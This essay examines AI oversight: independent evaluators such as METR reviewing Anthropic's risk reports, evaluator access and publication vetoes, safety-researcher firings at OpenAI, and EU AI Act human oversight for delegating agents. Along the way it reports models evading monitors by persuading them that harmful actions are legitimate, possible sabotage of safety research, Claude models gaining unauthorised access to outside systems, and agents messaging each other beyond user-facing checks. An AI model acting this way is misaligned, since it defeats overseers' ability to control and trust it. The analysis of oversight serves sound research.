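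A model's faults and its developer's interests need different remedies. A separate monitor, even one the developer owns, can avoid some of the model's faults, but it does nothing about the developer's interests. An outside evaluator has different interests, but it may share the model's faults if it uses the developer's model to read the evidence, as METR did when it investigated OpenAI's agents.

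Calling self-governance "incoherent" goes too far, because an internal team that finds a dangerous fault prevents the same harm whatever its work is called. Sawaf's better point is that even if internal checks were flawless, outsiders would have to take the company's word that they were.

Sawaf finds a similar weakness in today's outside regulation, because regulators and auditors learn about AI systems mainly through the developer's cooperation. The paper contrasts this with finance and medicine. In medicine, for example, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), not the manufacturer, decides whether a drug is fit to sell. But these outside judges also depend on the companies they judge. Drug companies run most of the trials whose results the FDA examines, and companies pay their own auditors. The important difference is that a drug company that withholds its data gets no approval, and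 one that falsifies its data breaks the law. These precedents therefore support requiring companies to give access at least as much as they support separating the judge from the company.

Sawaf proposes a layer of software between an AI system and its users, run by someone other than the developer. The layer would check everything passing in either direction before it took effect. Somebody would have to check the layer too, so Sawaf wants its decisions to be open to inspection. But a layer between the system and its users would have missed the messages that OpenAI's agents sent one another in July 2026. In a multi-agent system, it would have to cover the links between agents as well.

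### METR's review of Anthropic

Outside audits can test how much a company's own assessment misses. In its August report, Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models acting on aims their developers did not intend) was low on 15 July 2026. Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), responded on 20 October with *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight".

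Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. That reassurance won't last as models improve. They also doubted that the report's methods would reliably have detected a higher risk.

The Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) gives more of their reasons. To estimate whether its models could evade its monitoring, Anthropic had tested how well they could act covertly. The test left out tricks such as persuading a monitor that a harmful action is legitimate, and models later used such tricks in real incidents. Some of those incidents also involved a kind of hidden misalignment that Anthropic had considered unlikely in its report.

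The internal version included examples of worrying behaviour by models, and of how the monitoring had responded, that the public version left out. After reading them, the reviewers thought the monitoring was weaker, and models more likely to sabotage safety research, than the public evidence suggested. They recommended publishing four of the withheld items and having people attack the monitoring system from end to end to find its gaps. They also wanted Anthropic to consider how its models might corrupt the company's decisions about safety. If models could do that, the company's leaders would be relying on the systems they were supposed to oversee.

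METR had already reached a similar verdict in May 2026, when it agreed that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR considered too small, and had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR based its agreement on later evidence, including its own tests. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

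In all three reviews, METR accepted Anthropic's main conclusion but found important gaps in the case for it. Outside review can therefore be useful even when the developer controls access. METR's agreement is weaker evidence that the conclusions are correct, because much of what METR knew came from Anthropic.

A company preparing for an audit can also find something it had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes security tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic had found three such incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, it found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access,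 but found no other case as serious.

An outside evaluator would have had little chance of finding those incidents by reading a sample. If each incident took up one transcript, a random sample of one million of the 481 million transcripts would have had less than a 1 percent chance of including any of the four. The evaluator would have needed a program to search all the transcripts, and someone would have had to check that program.

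### What evaluators may see and publish

METR wrote its October review under terms that let Anthropic veto publication or remove any part of the text. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. But the possibility of a veto makes published reviews harder to interpret. If half of all reviews were critical and companies blocked half of those, only a third of the published reviews would be critical, and readers wouldn't know about the blocked ones.

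Five days before that review appeared, Anthropic announced better terms for future work. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. According to 春夏冬, six people received company equipment, desks and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. The exceptions include customer data, legally privileged material and details of how the models are built.

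METR no longer needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic can still require it to remove information in categories agreed beforehand, and has the final say on what falls into them. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Other evaluators have narrower rights. For the most limited projects, Anthropic decides what to show them and must approve what they publish.

Anthropic compares its arrangement with bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, had already rejected the comparison in September. He argued that METR has too few staff and close ties to the people it assesses, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some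 of them.

The staff shortage may ease, since METR reported in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. But money doesn't give METR authority over the companies it examines. Anthropic let METR in voluntarily, whereas a bank can't dismiss its examiners because it dislikes their findings.

Under Anthropic's own definition, an independent evaluator can't own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR comes closer to meeting this definition than the consultancy Accenture, which Anthropic pays directly for similar work. Anthropic thinks the money for such work should eventually come from a pooled fund or from governments, but neither source exists yet. METR still depends on developers operationally, because it can't study their internal systems without their permission.

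Wide access also doesn't guarantee that the public learns much. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely report their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could disclose the redactions and describe some of what was missing.

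This leaves readers relying on METR's judgement, which Cotra (2026) had warned against in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Cotra, who worked on METR's report about OpenAI's agents, argues that publishing the evidence lets other scientists check the evaluators' work. They would still have to trust METR not to lie, but they could judge whether it had interpreted the evidence correctly. Anthropic has a legitimate reason to keep some evidence from its competitors, but a second evaluator with the same access could at least check METR's interpretation without making the evidence public.

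### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Employees can help an evaluator by pointing out what the company has forgotten to show or would rather not show. Their position became a subject of public dispute on 9 October 2026, when OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

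OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three researchers broke policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how the communication with METR was handled, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what OpenAI had said about the firings had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

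The two accounts overlap. The researchers may have broken a rule about confidential information while trying to help an evaluator. If so, the dispute is partly about whether the rule was reasonable. The public statements aren't enough to settle this. OpenAI wrote the policies, investigated the alleged breach and decided on the penalty, the arrangement Sawaf objects to. An outside body with access to the investigation's files could judge whether the penalty was fair.

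Even if OpenAI's account of the firings is correct, employees who saw three colleagues lose their jobs after contact with an evaluator may decide to say less. Anthropic gives its staff clearer permission by encouraging them to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues working on the same risks. But that permission still comes from their employer, and a court or regulator could protect them more reliably.

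### Article 14 and agents that delegate

Regulators can also set requirements for the people who supervise AI systems directly. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which lawmakers adopted in 2024, requires companies to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. An overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
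- interpret its output correctly and stay alert to the tendency to trust it too much
- ignore, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

Another article requires the organisation using the system to give this job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Article 14 was originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to move the date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

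The steel buyers would probably not count as high-risk, because the Act's list covers uses that affect people's safety or rights. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that an agent that screens job applicants would count as high-risk. They also note that the Act does not define an agent, and that as of early 2026 the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically about agents.

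Suppose the firm's recruitment agent sends 400 applications to another company's agent to check qualifications. That agent passes the foreign degrees to a third, which wrongly rejects all of them. The human overseer receives a shortlist of ten people and can refuse it, as Article 14 requires. But nothing on the shortlist reveals the error, and her powers under the article, including the stop button, apply only to the first agent, the one system of the three that worked properly.

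Responsibility is also harder to assign. The Act gives separate duties to the provider that develops a system and the deployer that uses it. Nannini and colleagues report that legal scholars already find these fixed roles harder to apply when systems delegate and act through chains of tools. If the recruitment agent chooses its helpers while it runs, the firm may not know in advance whose systems it will be using.

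Nannini and colleagues recommend that providers begin with a complete inventory of an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. The inventory can cover delegation only if the firm limits the agent to helpers on an approved list. They also conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace can't currently meet the Act's requirements. To comply, a firm may therefore have to give up some of the flexibility that made agents attractive.

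Two proposals in November 2026 called for international rules on AI. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called for a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). A week later, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, urged countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His plan includes independent checks and disclosure of incidents (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Both are still proposals, so they give nobody new powers of inspection.

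### A circle with uneven links

The chain of institutional authority has something like a top. Courts can overrule companies and regulators, legislators can change the law that courts apply, and voters can replace the legislators, all without an AI developer's permission.

Overseers get their evidence mostly from the people and systems they oversee. Voters learn about AI from journalists and evaluators, who get much of their information from developers, and developers use their own models to search their records. Developers also try to influence the laws that will bind them. In an exchange that Mowshowitz reports, Amodei said that Anthropic had argued for a stronger version of a California AI law than the one that passed. Calvin complained that a draft bill Anthropic had shared with Congress would override significant parts of state law.

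In practice, the chain of oversight is closer to a circle than a hierarchy, because the people who make the final decisions need evidence from those they are judging to decide well. It is also weaker than Hurwicz's circle of guards, since METR can watch Anthropic but can't penalise it. Some apparently separate overseers also share advice. METR assists the European AI Office and is partnering with the AI Security Institute, a British government body. This gives more overseers access to scarce expertise, but they could also pick up METR's blind spots.

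Legal access would probably strengthen the circle most, especially if evaluators reported to a regulator that could order changes. At present, knowledge of faults and the power to order repairs belong to different organizations. To use invented figures, suppose an evaluator finds 60 percent of serious faults but persuades the developer to fix only half of them, so 30 percent are fixed. A regulator that can always force a repair but finds only 20 percent of faults gets only 20 percent fixed. If the evaluator tells the regulator everything it finds, the two can get at least 60 percent fixed.

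Other changes would make the evidence more independent. A levy on developers could pay evaluators without letting any developer choose who gets the money. Two evaluators using different models and methods would be less likely to miss the same fault. Employees could have a protected way to report problems to a regulator, with someone other than their employer judging any alleged breach of confidence. Regulators could also collect reports from organisations that AI systems have harmed, because those reports don't depend on the developer noticing the harm.

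Bank supervision shows that access and legal power don't guarantee effective oversight. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review found that its supervisors had identified weaknesses at the bank but had not made it fix them quickly enough. They had the authority to act. An AI regulator would need deadlines for acting on its examiners' findings, and someone outside the regulator to check whether it had met them.
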